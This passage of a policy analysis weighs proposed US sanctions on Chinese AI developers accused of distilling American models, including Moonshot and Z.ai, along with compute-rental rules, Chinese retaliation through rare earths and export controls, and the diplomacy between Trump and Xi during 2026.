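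The effect abroad is harder to estimate. Sharma argues that developing countries choose Chinese models because they are cheap and because a government can keep the weights and run them itself. Sanctions would not change either reason. They could even make Chinese models more attractive by reminding those governments that Washington can cut off technology it controls, since American companies mostly offer access to closed models that they can switch off. She proposes that the United States instead offer good open models of its own, with affordable computing power and finance.

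A supporter of sanctions could argue that foreign governments do respond to American pressure. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day after the United States objected. This case, which Sharma also mentions, shows that Washington can stop a conspicuous government project. But Washington is less likely to notice a software company in Kuala Lumpur downloading Qwen, because the company wouldn't announce it.

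Sanctions could also push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips. In 2025 DeepSeek designed a data format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it was released in spring 2026. If developers optimise their models for Huawei's chips because they cannot get Nvidia's, countries that adopt those models will have more reason to buy Huawei's chips too. Bessent thinks that prospect is distant, and said in November that China's chip industry was probably "many years behind".

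### Measures already slowing Chinese developers

Reuters reported on 26 November (via The Business Times) that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. One person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that new limits on renting computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which normally releases a major model every six months, expected to need a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

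According to a report summarised in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), a person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot was also reportedly trying to rent more computing power in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed to the new limits because it has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

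Moonshot released K3 in July, so its usual schedule would bring Kimi K4 in about January 2027. A six-month delay would move it to the middle of that year. If American developers kept up their pace, K4 would face rivals with an extra six months of progress, almost as much as the average gap since 2023.

The sources are unusually useful because people close to Chinese developers, unlike American accusers, have little to gain from saying that those developers depend on distillation. If safeguards did delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai had been relying on distillation at least to stay on schedule. The delay would also be evidence against Just Security's low opinion of private defences from earlier in the year.

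But the evidence is thin. It comes from a few anonymous people, and an employee might blame American restrictions for a delay that began with a failed training run. Nobody knows when GLM-5.5 would have been ready without the safeguards. It is about four times the size of the model Z.ai released in its place, and large models often run late for ordinary technical reasons.

The computing rule can't explain why Z.ai missed its November target, because the rule took effect only on 19 November. The sources were forecasting its effects, and Moonshot's forecast assumed losing all its computing power abroad, but the rule still allows smaller amounts without a licence. There are early signs of an effect on the market. The Business Times says that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen 7 per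 cent since the end of October, though a price can fall that much for many reasons.

The figures for distillation itself are ambiguous too. In February Anthropic linked 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and in September it linked more than 23 million, according to Constantin. Moonshot may have distilled more as the defences improved, or Anthropic may have become better at spotting existing distillation. The move to Google's and Meta's models is more informative, because it shows that a developer can go to a third American company when two improve their defences. The defences will therefore work much better if all the leading companies have them.

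| Measure | How it could slow a Chinese developer | How the developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| American developers' defences | Fewer good answers to train on | Distil a model with weaker defences |
| November computing rule | Less computing power to rent abroad | Rent smaller amounts, or use Chinese chips |
| Entity List | Loss of American software and technical help; harder access to chips | Buy ordinary goods through a new subsidiary |
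| Blocking sanctions | Loss of American customers, dollar payments and nervous foreign suppliers | Trade in yuan with companies that do no American business |

An Entity List designation would now add little to the limits on Moonshot's computing power. Blocking sanctions would add more, because a European data centre that could lawfully rent Moonshot a few hundred chips might refuse if it risked being sanctioned itself. The sanctions would also reduce Moonshot's income. Its revenue from selling access to its models had reportedly tripled since K3's release, according to Sharma, and its proposed deals with American cloud companies would be illegal. With less income, Moonshot would buy fewer chips, but it would also have more reason to save money by distilling.

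### China's position and its means of retaliation

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) answered Bessent on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called the threat of sanctions "AI hegemonism". It argued that Chinese models had come out very soon after the leading American ones and had overtaken them in some abilities. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

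The point about timing has some merit, since Fable was probably too new to have shaped all of K3. The charge of double standards is weaker. DeepSeek publishes R1 under a licence that lets anyone train on the model's answers, so an American company can do so without false accounts. The ministry did not name any American company that had distilled a Chinese model by deception.

MOFCOM also quoted the Americans who opposed sanctions, including the start-ups and unnamed multinationals, and promised "all necessary measures" if any action caused substantive harm. Chinese ministries often use that phrase, and did so again in October after the United States sanctioned Linwei Ding's start-up and its investors over Google's trade secrets. According to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), the ministry called the sanctions "egregious" but did not specify its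 measures.

In June, after the Pentagon added companies to its list of Chinese military companies, China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) lists them. Most work in defence, but two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build an American supply of rare earths. The ban also covers companies in other countries that pass on goods of Chinese origin, much as American export controls still apply to American chips once they are abroad. The Pentagon's list mainly affects Pentagon contracts, so China would probably respond more strongly to blocking sanctions on Moonshot or Alibaba.

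American AI developers sell very little in China, so Beijing has few ways to punish them directly. Its strongest alternative is to restrict rare earth exports. These metals go into the powerful magnets used in electric motors, missiles and hard drives, and the heavier ones, such as dysprosium, keep the magnets working at high temperatures. China refines nearly all the heavy rare earths. Just Security, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate them and few other options if supplies stopped.

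China has already used this power. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it ran out of magnets. In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries, China announced much wider controls. Both governments suspended their new rules the following month, so the United States gave up a sanctions measure in return for minerals. That exchange is the closest precedent for a dispute over Moonshot.

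Complying with sanctions could also expose American companies to lawsuits in China. Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, a Chinese company can sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against it. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, Apple would have to remove the Kimi app from its American store, and Moonshot could then sue Apple in China, where Apple makes and sells many phones.

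China may eventually restrict its models itself. On 16 October it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public, so it would not affect K3, and it offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

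A licensing system would nevertheless let Beijing stop developers from publishing new weights, whereas the Treasury cannot recall weights that are already public. Sharma argues that countries using Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. The same is true of American companies that build products on Qwen or Kimi. If Beijing withheld new versions in retaliation, it would hurt those companies, but it would also cut off American access to new Chinese models, as supporters of a US ban want.

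### Why sanctions had not followed by December

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and the administration made its threats between the meetings. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the first two meetings produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, an agreement to communicate better about the risks of AI, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

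In July Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, and in September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng for the last preparatory talks before Xi's visit, according to The Star's *Scott Bessent confirms weekend meeting with He Lifeng* (2026). Sanctioning Moonshot in August or September would have put at risk a summit he was personally arranging. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump and Xi agreed at that summit to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. Sanctions now would endanger that channel.

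In Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States and China agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) adds that the two sides would draw up an action plan for stable relations, and that Xi wanted more coordination on keeping AI under human control. Neither account includes any commitment on distillation. Bessent said the United States did not want to separate its economy from China's: "We just need to de-risk."

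The administration listed no developer for distillation after either summit, but the truce did not stop it from acting against other Chinese targets. It sanctioned Ding's start-up in October, announced the computing rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and put an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List a few days after the meeting. It seems to have avoided listing China's best-known developers while restricting the chips they use, which probably hurts them more than a listing would.

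Diplomacy is the best-supported explanation for this, because in June the administration was reportedly already holding back DeepSeek's listing for diplomatic reasons. For the months after July, this explanation is inferred from timing. Industry opposition must also have mattered, and officials may have doubted that sanctions would achieve much once anyone could download K3's weights. Bessent may also have preferred to keep the threat of sanctions as leverage.

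Congress is likely to be less patient. Jensen Huang, the most prominent opponent of banning Chinese models, resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over an extramarital affair, and the board reinstated him on 23 November (Xinhua, *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director*, 2026). Press reports had claimed that his relationship with a Chinese businesswoman exposed Nvidia to security risks. The board said it had consulted senior officials and found no such risk, and Beijing called the allegations of spying smears. Trump said he had persuaded the board to take Huang back.

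Members of both parties objected, according to *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Elizabeth Warren is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January. The committee has been considering the BLADE Act on distillation, and Warren wants to pass stricter export controls on chips. Dominic Chiu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expects American policy to split into "two increasingly divergent tracks", with Congress pressing for restrictions while the White House bargains.

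Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reported that they would probably have to decide there what to do about the tariff truce.
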